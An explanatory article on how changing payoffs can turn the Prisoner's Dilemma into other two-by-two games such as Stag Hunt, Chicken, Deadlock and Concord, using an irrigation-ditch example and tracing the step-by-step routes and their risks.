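# Escaping the Prisoner's Dilemma by Changing the Payoffs: Routes to Win-Win Games and Their Risks

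## What is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and what would count as escaping it?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The game comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it as a simple model of a clash between individual and common interest. Two fishing crews on one lake face such a clash if both would gain from smaller catches, but each would gain even more by fishing hard while the other holds back.

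According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The economist Rasmusen (2005) republished Tucker's handout, dating it to May 1950 and giving its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but its earliest known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

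In the story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whether he expects the other to stay silent or to confess, because he either goes free or avoids the long sentence. Both therefore confess, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent.

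The same argument applies where no crime is involved, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other, and each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. So they don't exchange caps, even though both would prefer that to keeping their own. Markets have to overcome or avoid this problem every time two people trade.

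### The payoffs and the argument for defecting

Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs with letters. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate and P, the punishment, when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which both players rank these T > R > P > S. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the customary values of 5 points for T, 3 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S. The table lists Row's payoff before Column's.

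| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. The same is true for Column. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to work this out. Talking beforehand wouldn't help them much, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and a player who cares only about those payoffs gains by breaking it.

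A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switched from mutual defection to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player could rise from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player could rise from 0 to 1 by defecting.

Mutual defection, the only stable outcome, is also a poor one. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3, but neither player can make that move alone. The move is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. No other outcome in the table allows a Pareto improvement, so mutual defection is the only one that both players would agree to leave. From mutual cooperation, for instance, any change that raises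 one player's payoff to 5 lowers the other's to 0.

### Ranks and amounts

The dominance argument depended only on the order of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so we can replace them with ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), giving T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. These *ordinal* payoffs show which outcomes a player prefers, but not by how much. *Cardinal* payoffs are amounts, such as points, money or years in prison, whose differences are also meaningful.

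The order in which each player ranks the possible outcomes determines which game they are playing. Payoffs of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 therefore describe the same ordinal game as 5, 3, 1 and 0. When only ranks count, two players with two choices each can face 78 different games without ties, according to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025). Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 taxonomy of those 78 games puts the Prisoner's Dilemma in a category of its own. It is the game with a single, firmly stable outcome in which neither player gets their best payoff and there is another outcome both would prefer.

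The ranking of the payoffs also shows whether changing the amounts has changed the game. If anyone who defects alone loses one point, T falls from 5 to 4, but defecting still dominates and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the penalty is exactly two points, T equals R, and defecting is still never worse than cooperating and sometimes better. If the penalty is three points, T falls to 2, below the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The ranking is then R > T > P > S, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

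Payoff ranks cannot show how hard a game is to play well. The two Stag Hunts below have identical ranks. The averages on the right are a player's expected payoffs when the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| R | T | P | S | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Mutual cooperation is best for both players in each game, but a player with no idea what the partner will do should cooperate in the upper game and defect in the lower one.

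The sizes of the payoffs also matter within the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual numbers, the pair gets 6 points in total if both cooperate and 5 if only one defects. Raising T from 5 to 7 keeps the payoffs in the same order but increases the second total to 7. Two players who took turns defecting would then average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. Even without coordinating, they would average about 3.08 each if they cooperated independently with a probability of five in six. Many researchers therefore also require R to be at least half of T plus S, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest possible total.

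There is evidence that the sizes of the payoffs affect cooperation even when their ranking stays the same. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 1,993 participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs. They played for money and did not learn the results between games. Some cooperated, and more did so when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have defected in every game, whatever the amounts.

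### What people call an escape

In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of psychological research, Dawes (1980) described proposed ways out of the dilemma, ranging from dictatorship through "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" to appeals to conscience. Some leave the payoffs alone and rely on the players to choose differently, while others change the payoffs or what the players care about.

The best-known argument for cooperating without changing the payoffs involves a partner who thinks exactly as you do. If the two of you are bound to make the same choice, you will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so cooperating is better. Even if the likeness is imperfect, cooperating has the higher expected payoff with the usual numbers as long as the chance that your choices match exceeds five in seven. The reply is that your choice does not cause your partner's, so whatever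 your partner does, you would get more by defecting. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, though both sides accept the same payoffs.

The objection to cooperating is simpler when players choose independently. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), each cooperator "is choosing less rather than more". Critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore have concluded that if cooperation among rational people were a Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem would have no solution. The experiments do not refute them. Gächter and colleagues say that their tables list money and that they make no claim about how money relates to everything a participant values. Someone who gives up two dollars to avoid cheating a stranger may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma when payoffs are measured in money, but in a different game when they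 are measured by that person's own preferences.

Changing the payoffs avoids the quarrel because the players can still choose whatever suits them best. In the prison story, the prosecutor has already changed the payoffs with an offer that sets the accomplices against each other. Payoffs can also be changed to encourage cooperation. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider taxes that depend on what both players did, and show that such taxes can turn the dilemma into several other games. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, has shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation in mind, and points to rules with enforceable penalties for defectors or better returns for cooperators. He grants that some game theorists find this kind of solution obvious or trivial, but argues that it is often the one that matters in real social dilemmas.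 Repeated play also changes the payoffs, since the prospect of future rounds affects what a player gains by defecting now.

A change in what players value can also end the dilemma, even if the money stays the same. Suppose each player adds three quarters of the other's points to their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 5.25 to each, while defecting on a cooperator is worth only 5. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3.75, while defecting in return is worth 1.75. Such players cooperate whatever they expect from each other. If they add only a fifth of the other's points, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5, mutual cooperation 3.6, mutual defection 1.2 and cooperating with a defector 1. That is the same ranking as in the original game, so both still defect, though they regret the result more. An appeal to conscience therefore ends the dilemma only if it is strong enough to change how the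 players rank the outcomes.

### When has a change of payoffs succeeded?

A change to the game might count as a success by any of three standards. The first is that the dilemma is gone, meaning that the players' incentives no longer hold them in an outcome that both would trade for another. The second is that both players rank the same outcome best, which makes the game a *win-win game*. The third is that the players can be expected to reach that outcome. Authors who write about "solving" the dilemma do not always say which standard they mean, and a game can meet one and fail another.

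Deadlock, the game with the ranking T > P > R > S, meets only the standard that the dilemma be gone. Suppose pollution ruins the benefit the two fishing crews would get from restraint, so that R falls from 3 to 0.5. Both crews keep fishing hard, and each still gets 1. The dilemma is gone because no other outcome would be better for both, but neither crew is better off than before. The crews also don't share a best outcome, because only one of them can get the top payoff of 5.

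The Stag Hunt fully meets only the win-win standard. With T cut to 2, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the most either can get, so neither has a reason to defect. Mutual defection is worse for both, but it is still an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Whether the players reach their best outcome now depends on what each expects of the other, which is why Bruns still classes the Stag Hunt as a social dilemma. Skyrms writes that rational players can settle on the better equilibrium but "need a measure of trust to do so".

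To meet all the standards, a change must also deal with the risk of cooperating alone. If the fine on lone defectors stays in place and a lone cooperator receives 1.5 in compensation, the ranking becomes R > T > S > P. This is Concord, which Helbing and Lozano call the harmony game. Cooperating now yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy, and players need to know only their own payoffs to choose it.

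## Which changes in ranking turn it into which game?

The fine that turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt moved R above T in each player's ranking, and the compensation that then produced Concord moved S above P. Each of these changes is a *swap*, an exchange of two neighbouring ranks. A high swap exchanges a player's best and second-best outcomes, a middle swap exchanges the second-best and second-worst, and a low swap exchanges the two worst. Enough swaps can turn any ranking into any other, so the number of swaps between two games roughly measures how different they are.

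### A map of the games

A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways without ties, so two players' rankings combine in 24 × 24 = 576 ways, the figure that *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives in its review of earlier classifications. Exchanging the rows or the columns of a payoff table only relabels the strategies, so each game appears four times among the 576, and only 144 are different. Twelve of these are symmetric, meaning that the players would face the same table if they traded places. The other 132 form 66 pairs whose members differ only in which player is Row. Counting each pair as one game gives the 78 games that Rapoport and Guyer listed in 1966.

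*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* sets out the rules Rapoport and Guyer used to sort their games by what they expected players to do. Players with a dominant strategy use it, and a player without one gives the best reply to a partner who has one. If neither player has a dominant strategy but only one outcome is efficient (allows no Pareto improvement), the players choose the strategies that lead to it. Otherwise, each chooses the strategy whose worst result is least bad. By these rules the Stag Hunt is a game without conflict, because mutual cooperation is its only efficient outcome. The rules assume that the players will reach this outcome, so they leave out the risk of cooperating alone.

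*Topology of 2x2 Games* (Goforth and Robinson, 2005) shows how one game can turn into another by arranging all 144 in a "periodic table". Neighbouring games differ by one swap of adjacent outcomes in one player's ranking. Each player's ranking allows three such swaps, so every game has six neighbours.

The table has four layers of 36 games. A game's layer depends on whether the two players' best outcomes lie in the same cell, the same row, the same column or diagonally opposite cells. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are diagonally opposite, because each player's best outcome is to defect alone. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) points out that win-win games, where the best outcomes share a cell, make up a quarter of the table. This is because Column's best outcome can lie in any of four cells, only one of which is also Row's best. Low and middle swaps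 don't move the best outcomes, so every route from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a win-win game includes at least one high swap.

No flat drawing can show all the links between games. Chicken and Concord, for instance, are in opposite corners of the printed table, even though a high swap by each player turns one into the other. According to Bruns, the map is a torus, a surface like a doughnut's, but with 37 holes.

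*Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games* (Bruns, 2010) groups the games into families by the players' payoffs at equilibrium. In a "second best" game, both players get their second-best payoff, while in an "unfair" game, one gets the best and the other the second-worst. Of the 144 games, 108 have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none, according to *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models that draws on the same map.

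If payoffs were random, only one game in 144 would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bruns sees this as reason to think that researchers' interest in tragedy has distorted expectations and that social dilemmas may be fairly rare. He grants that how often each game occurs in practice is an empirical question. Payoffs in a fishery or a pasture are not random, so the count is weak evidence of how common the dilemma is there.

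### One swap by both players

Two farmers share an irrigation ditch that silts up every winter. Each can cooperate by spending a week digging it out, or stay at home. If both dig, the ditch runs full. If only one digs, both get some water, but too little to make the digger's week of work worthwhile. If neither digs, they get a trickle. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each farmer would most like the neighbour to dig alone, then both to dig, then neither to dig, and would least like to dig alone.

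A farmer deciding whether to dig chooses between T and R if the neighbour digs, and between P and S if the neighbour stays at home. *Greed* is T minus R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. *Fear* is P minus S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) uses the same two differences under the name "dilemma strengths". Greed and fear are both positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection dominates. A high swap makes greed negative, and a low swap makes fear negative. A middle swap leaves defection dominant because it exchanges R and P, which no player chooses between.

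Each change below applies to both farmers' rankings, which takes two steps on the map. If only one farmer's ranking changes, the result is one of the asymmetric games in between. The tables show ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with equilibria in bold.

**High swap: Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

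A new crop that pays well only when the ditch runs full might lead the farmers to make a high swap. Each would now rather dig with the neighbour than let the neighbour dig alone. Similarly, Bruns suggests that the Stag Hunt may be the better model for shared pastures if herders can control access and careful grazing makes the land much more productive. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can share a stag if they work together, or settle for smaller game alone.

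Repetition can have the same effect without changing any single year's payoffs. Suppose the farmers will face the original dilemma for ten years, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each must choose either to defect every year or to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first year and then copying the neighbour's previous move. Two farmers who play tit-for-tat get 30 points each. A steady defector gets 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another steady defector, while tit-for-tat gets 9 against a steady defector. These totals have the same ranking as the payoffs in a Stag Hunt.

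Greed has gone from the Stag Hunt but fear remains, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium and the game can still end badly.

**Low swap: Chicken (T > R > S > P)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **Row defects** | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

A very bad winter could cause a low swap by blocking the ditch completely, so that both farmers lose their harvest if nobody digs. Digging alone is still a poor outcome, but it is better than losing the harvest. This swap turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, also called Snowdrift or Hawk-Dove. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Bruns makes the same distinction between the two games for fisheries. If overfishing leaves some profit, the crews may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if it destroys the fishery,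 Chicken may fit better.

In each equilibrium in the table, one farmer digs and the other stays home. Each would rather be the one at home, but if both stay home, they get the worst outcome. Mutual cooperation would give each their second-best payoff, but greed makes it unstable.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with a certain probability. At that probability, cooperating and defecting pay the same on average, so neither player can gain by changing. It equals

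(S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The same formula gives the share of cooperators at which a large population settles, if its members meet at random and gradually switch to whichever strategy is earning more. With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, one member in five cooperates if S is raised from 0 to 1.5, and one in three if it is raised to 2. The share of cooperators therefore rises gradually from zero as S increases above P. Helbing and Lozano model such populations and contrast this continuous transition with the sudden one they find on the route to the Stag Hunt, where either cooperation takes over or everyone keeps defecting.

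### Deadlock

**Middle swap: Deadlock (T > P > R > S)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | **3, 3** |

A middle swap would happen if a water company laid a pipe past both farms and sold water cheaply. Ditch water would then only save the farmers money on their bills, and even a full ditch would save each of them less than a week's work is worth. Each farmer would rather they both stayed at home than both dug. Each would still like it best if only the neighbour dug, because the ditch water would be free, and digging alone would still be the worst outcome.

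Greed and fear are both positive, so the farmers stay at home, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An outsider who saw only this couldn't tell which game they were in, or whether an enforceable agreement to dig would help them. Such an agreement would make both farmers better off in the Prisoner's Dilemma but worse off in Deadlock.

Mutual defection is efficient here, because any other outcome leaves at least one farmer worse off. By Rapoport and Guyer's rules, Deadlock is therefore a "strongly stable" game, without the deficient equilibrium that sets the Prisoner's Dilemma apart. Each farmer still gets only a second-best outcome, and they still disagree over which of them should cooperate while the other defects.

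Deadlock also requires no trust, because neither player needs a promise from the other or a guess about what the other will do. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, note that the equilibrium choice is the least risky one and can bring the best outcome if the other player makes a mistake. A farmer who stays at home gets 3 if the neighbour does the same and 4 if the neighbour digs by mistake. A farmer who digs gets at most 2.

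No change from Deadlock's equilibrium can benefit both players in a single round, but if the payoffs are the right size, both can sometimes do better over several rounds. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, studies groups in which defecting dominates but the total payoff is highest when only some members cooperate. Deadlock can be like this. The two fishing crews for whom pollution has made restraint nearly worthless might have T at 5, P at 1, R at 0.5 and S at 0. They would get 2 points between them if both fished hard, but 5 if only one did. The crew that held back would get 0 instead of 1, and Stark acknowledges that such solutions come at the cooperators' expense. If the crews took turns holding back, however, each would average 2.5 points a season instead of 1. If T were only 1.5, the ranking would be the same, but taking turns would average 0.75, so the crews would do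 better to keep fishing hard.

### Two swaps away

From each of Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock, one swap leads back to the Prisoner's Dilemma and two lead to other games. Those six onward swaps produce only five different games, because two of them lead to Concord. The table uses Bruns's names, and its last column shows the ranks the players get when each plays a definite strategy.

| Game | Ranking | Reached through | Equilibrium |
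|---|---|---|---|
| Concord | R > T > S > P | Stag Hunt or Chicken | Both cooperate (4, 4) |
| Assurance | R > P > T > S | Stag Hunt | Both cooperate (4, 4) or both defect (3, 3) |
| Peace | P > T > R > S | Deadlock | Both defect (4, 4) |
| Compromise | T > P > S > R | Deadlock | Both defect (3, 3) |
| Battle | T > S > R > P | Chicken | Only one defects (4 for the defector, 3 for the cooperator) |

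Concord, Assurance and Peace are win-win games. In Compromise and Battle, T is still the highest payoff, but mutual cooperation is now worse than cooperating alone, as it might be if two people digging got in each other's way. In Compromise, both farmers stay at home. In Battle, they agree that exactly one of them should dig but disagree about which one.

**Concord.** The high swap exchanges T with R and the low swap exchanges P with S. Neither affects the other, so the routes through Stag Hunt and Chicken both reach Concord. If the farmers have a crop that needs a full ditch, and also stand to lose the harvest if nobody digs, each does better by digging whatever the neighbour does. In Stag Hunt, the players agree on the best outcome but need to trust each other to reach it. In Chicken, each player has a reason to cooperate if the other defects, but they disagree about who should do so. Bruns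 suggests that Chicken may be easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is only one swap from Concord for each player. That would follow only if all swaps were equally hard to make, and we can't tell from the ranks whether they are.

A further middle swap, which lifts S above T, turns Concord into Harmony (R > S > T > P). Cooperating is dominant in both games, but Harmony is more secure because cooperating remains dominant if both players' rankings change by any one further swap. From Concord, a high swap leads back to Chicken and a low swap to the Stag Hunt. Bruns warns of this kind of decay where people have made rules that reward cooperation or punish defection, but violations then become harder to detect or enforcement weakens.

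Authors use "harmony" in different ways. *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* uses "Harmony Game" for the ranking R > T > S > P, which is Concord. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) uses "Harmony" for both rankings. Players should cooperate in either game, so the difference rarely affects predictions about what they will do, but it does affect how much the payoffs can change before they should stop cooperating.

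**Assurance.** Farmers in the Stag Hunt could reach Assurance if their village fined anyone who stayed at home while the neighbour dug. With a heavy enough fine, a farmer would rather that nobody dug than be the only one at home. Nobody pays if neither digs, so T falls below P while P doesn't change. Each farmer still does best by matching the neighbour's choice, so both equilibria survive. If a larger fine pushed T below S as well, the ranking would become R > P > S > T, which Bruns calls Coordination. There, Bruns notes, the choice that avoids the worst payoff also leads to the best outcome. A fine on lone defectors can thus make digging the cautious choice, but it can't make digging dominant, because it doesn't remove the fear of digging alone, and a farmer would still do better to stay at home if the neighbour did.

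Bruns considers the Stag Hunt more perilous than Assurance because mutual defection is both players' second-worst outcome in the Stag Hunt and their second-best in Assurance. That comparison can mislead, because the two farmers who fail to cooperate get the same trickle of water before and after the village introduces its fine. Mutual defection has gone up a rank only because defecting alone has become worse.

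**Peace** arises from Deadlock when P rises above T. The water company could bring this about by offering a discount, worth more than the free ditch water, if both farms bought all their water from it. Each farmer's best outcome would then be for both to stay at home. Staying at home is still dominant, so neither farmer needs to trust the other. Peace therefore passes every test for a successful change of payoffs, because the dilemma is gone, the players agree on the best outcome, and each can be expected to do their part.

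But the two farmers have agreed not to dig. The route through Deadlock to Peace makes acting separately more attractive until neither player wants the joint project, and the ditch silts up. Whether this is a success depends on what the project was for. If the ditch existed only to water these two farms, the pipe does the ditch's job better. If farms downstream also relied on the ditch, they have lost their water, and a table of two players' payoffs doesn't include that loss. An arrangement between two countries or two companies could likewise be win-win for them and bad for everyone else.

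Peace can also arise without any gain to the players. Suppose mutual defection still gives each player 1 point and cooperating alone gives 0, while T falls from 5 to 0.8 and R from 3 to 0.5. The ranking is now P > T > R > S, and mutual defection gives both players their best available outcome. Each gets the same 1 point as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the game is win-win only because the higher payoffs are gone.

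### What the ranks leave out

Like the two Stag Hunts compared earlier, two games of Chicken can share a ranking and still call for very different play. Suppose both have T at 5, R at 3 and S at 1, but mutual defection gives each player 0 in the milder game and −9 in the harsher one. If the players have no way to settle who gives way, and play the equilibrium in which each chooses at random, each cooperates with probability 1/3 in the milder game and 5/6 in the harsher one. Both defect in 4 meetings out of 9 in the milder game, but in only 1 out of 36 in the harsher. The greater danger makes them cooperate so much more often that their average payoff rises from about 1.67 to 2.67, though only as long as each judges the other correctly. If both stubbornly defect, they do far worse in the harsher game.

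In repeated Chicken, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranking doesn't determine whether steady cooperation gives a higher average payoff than taking turns to defect. The two are equal when 2R = T + S. Goforth and Robinson call this boundary the "reconciliation line", and it runs through the middle of some games on the map.

*Effective choice in all the symmetric 2 × 2 games* (Goforth and Robinson, 2012) compared strategies across the whole range of payoffs in the twelve symmetric games. A strategy's performance depended on the actual payoff amounts and was seldom consistent across all games with the same ranking. Bruns reports that the map gave Goforth and Robinson, its originators, a unified way to understand how games are related but not a unified set of solutions, especially when players meet repeatedly and can measure their payoffs well enough to weigh one against another.

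Goforth and Robinson found a strategy that produces efficient outcomes in all twelve symmetric games if both players use it. The strategy uses the payoffs and the players' earlier choices. A map of rankings shows neither payoff sizes nor the history of play, so someone who knew only a game's place on the map couldn't follow the strategy.

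## What happens when the payoffs change step by step?

The swaps described so far changed both players' rankings together. In practice, a change may affect only one player, or affect one long before the other. For example, a new crop may suit the soil on one farm but not on the neighbouring farm. A swap in only one player's ranking, called a *one-sided change*, leads to one of the asymmetric games between the symmetric ones.

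The two farmers with the silted ditch are Ana and Ben. The tables below give Ana's rank before Ben's, with equilibria in bold.

### One swap from the Prisoner's Dilemma

**High swap: Asymmetric Dilemma**

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana digs** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana stays home** | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

Suppose only Ana plants the crop that pays well when the ditch runs full. She would now rather dig with Ben than leave him to dig alone. Ben's ranking hasn't changed, so he still does better by staying home whatever she does. Ana can work this out, and digging alone is her worst outcome, so she stays home too. They get the same trickle of water as before, and both would still gain by digging together. The only difference is that Ana would now keep an agreement to dig if she trusted Ben to keep it.

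**Low swap: Called Bluff**

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana digs** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **Ana stays home** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

Suppose instead that Ana, but not Ben, will lose her harvest if nobody digs. Ben stays at home as before, so Ana digs alone to save her harvest. She may threaten to leave the ditch blocked, but Ben knows she would hurt herself by doing so. He gets his best outcome and she gets her second-worst.

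The ranks don't show whether the change helps or hurts Ana. With the usual payoffs, each farmer gets 1 in the original dilemma. If a subsidy raises Ana's payoff for digging alone from 0 to 1.5, she digs and gets 1.5. If instead her payoff when nobody digs falls from 1 to −1, she digs and gets 0. Ben gets 5 in both cases.

**Middle swap: Total Conflict**

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
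| **Ana digs** | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana stays home** | 4, 1 | **3, 2** |

If a water company laid its pipe past Ana's farm only, her ranking would become that of Deadlock. Both farmers would stay at home, as in the dilemma, but no other outcome would be better for both. Their ranks add up to 5 in every cell, so any change that Ben prefers makes Ana worse off. An agreement that both should dig would now help only Ben. He might still be able to pay Ana to dig if a full ditch is worth much more to him than her week of work is to her, but the payment would change the ranking again.

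### One swap before Concord

Reaching Concord takes a high swap and a low swap from each player, and the last of these four swaps can be high or low. The game just before Concord may be very good or very unequal.

**From Stag Hunt, one low swap: Anticipation**

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana digs** | **4, 4** | 2, 3 |
| **Ana stays home** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both farmers have planted the new crop, and Ana would also lose her harvest if nobody dug. Digging is now her dominant strategy. Ben does best by matching whatever she does, so he digs too, and both get their best outcome. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, although Ben's fear of digging alone is as great as before.

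As Bruns notes, this depends on Ben realising or learning what Ana will do. If Ben knew only his own payoffs and wanted to avoid his worst outcome, he would stay at home. Concord doesn't have this weakness, because digging is dominant for both. Bruns adds that if the two can make binding deals, either might threaten to hold back to win a larger share of the gains.

*Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* (2024) describes a change of this sort, one of eight ways it identifies to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a cooperative game. In its example, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for defecting alone. The method cuts the payoff for defecting alone to −1.01 for both players, but raises the payoff for cooperating alone, from −4 to −2.99, for only one of them. These three swaps are the fewest that can leave mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium. Both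 players must lose the incentive to defect on a cooperator (greed), and at least one must lose the incentive to defect on a defector (fear), or both could remain stuck in defection.

**From Chicken, one high swap: Hegemony**

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana digs** | 4, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **Ana stays home** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, either farmer might end up doing the work. If Ana alone then plants the new crop, digging becomes her dominant strategy, and Ben can exploit this by staying at home. In the milder game of Chicken from the previous section, each player averaged about 1.67 in the equilibrium where both chose at random. If Ana's payoff from digging together rises from 3 to 6, she digs every time and gets 1, while Ben gets 5. She receives less than before even though she has more to gain from cooperation. Bruns connects this with economist Mancur Olson's phrase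 "the exploitation of the great by the small".

Another middle swap by Ana leads to Samaritan's Dilemma, where she ranks digging alone second-best and Ben still leaves the work to her. One high swap by either player would turn this into a win-win game. Ben might come to prefer doing his share, perhaps because someone can hold him to his commitments. Or Ana might come to prefer doing the work by herself, which Bruns links to compassion and to accepting that the other side is already doing what it can. In Hegemony, only Ben's swap would create a win-win game, since Ana would need more than one swap to make digging alone her favourite outcome.

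### Twenty-four routes to Concord

The four swaps that turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Concord can be made in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The table lists every game these orders can pass through, with the ranks Ana and Ben get in equilibrium when each plays a definite strategy. The names are Bruns's, including NcPd, the code for a game in which one player has Concord's ranking and the other has the Prisoner's Dilemma's.

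| Ana's ranking | Ben: Prisoner's Dilemma | Ben: Stag Hunt | Ben: Chicken | Ben: Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Prisoner's Dilemma (2, 2) | Asymmetric Dilemma (2, 2) | Called Bluff (4, 2) | NcPd (4, 2) |
| **Stag Hunt** | Asymmetric Dilemma (2, 2) | Stag Hunt (4, 4) or (2, 2) | Endless (none) | Anticipation (4, 4) |
| **Chicken** | Called Bluff (2, 4) | Endless (none) | Chicken (4, 2) or (2, 4) | Hegemony (4, 2) |
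| **Concord** | NcPd (2, 4) | Anticipation (4, 4) | Hegemony (2, 4) | Concord (4, 4) |

The whole table follows from three rules. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both players have made the high swap. Mutual defection is an equilibrium when neither has made the low swap. One player digging alone is an equilibrium when the digger has made the low swap and the player who stays home hasn't made the high swap. So a player who has lost the fear of cooperating alone can be exploited until the other player has lost the greed that makes exploitation attractive.

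In Endless, none of the conditions holds. Suppose Ana has made only the low swap and Ben only the high one. If both are digging, Ana does better by going home. Ben then stops, because he won't dig alone. With nobody digging, Ana starts again to save her harvest, and Ben joins her because he would rather dig with her than leave it to her. Then Ana goes home again. They never settle on one outcome, though the game has an equilibrium in which each of them chooses at random.

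Only four of the 24 orders avoid exploitation, rivalry and endless cycling. Any order that starts with a low swap leads straight to Called Bluff, which rules out twelve. If Ana makes a high swap first, a low swap by her then gives NcPd, where she digs and Ben doesn't, while a low swap by Ben gives Endless. If Ben makes a high swap instead, the result is the Stag Hunt. From there, either player's low swap leads to Anticipation, and the other's completes Concord. The safe orders therefore finish both high swaps before any low swap, and there are four of them because either player can go first at each stage.

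Of the 20 other orders, 18 pass through at least one game whose only equilibrium gives one player the best outcome and the other the second-worst. The remaining two avoid these one-sided games but pass through Endless. The count weights all orders equally, but real changes don't arrive in random order. A rule that takes effect for both players on the same day also avoids the in-between games, although two simultaneous low swaps still lead through Chicken.

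The safe route brings no certain gain until the third swap, since both farmers still stay at home after the first and may do so after the second. By contrast, a subsidy that takes Ana to Called Bluff gets the ditch partly cleared straight away. Anyone who judges a reform by its first results may therefore prefer the riskier order.

### Getting stuck halfway

In Called Bluff, Ben already has his best outcome, and Bruns notes that such a player has no incentive to change the game further. The players may then be stuck in the transition. They are no longer in a social dilemma by the usual definition, because no other outcome would be better for both.

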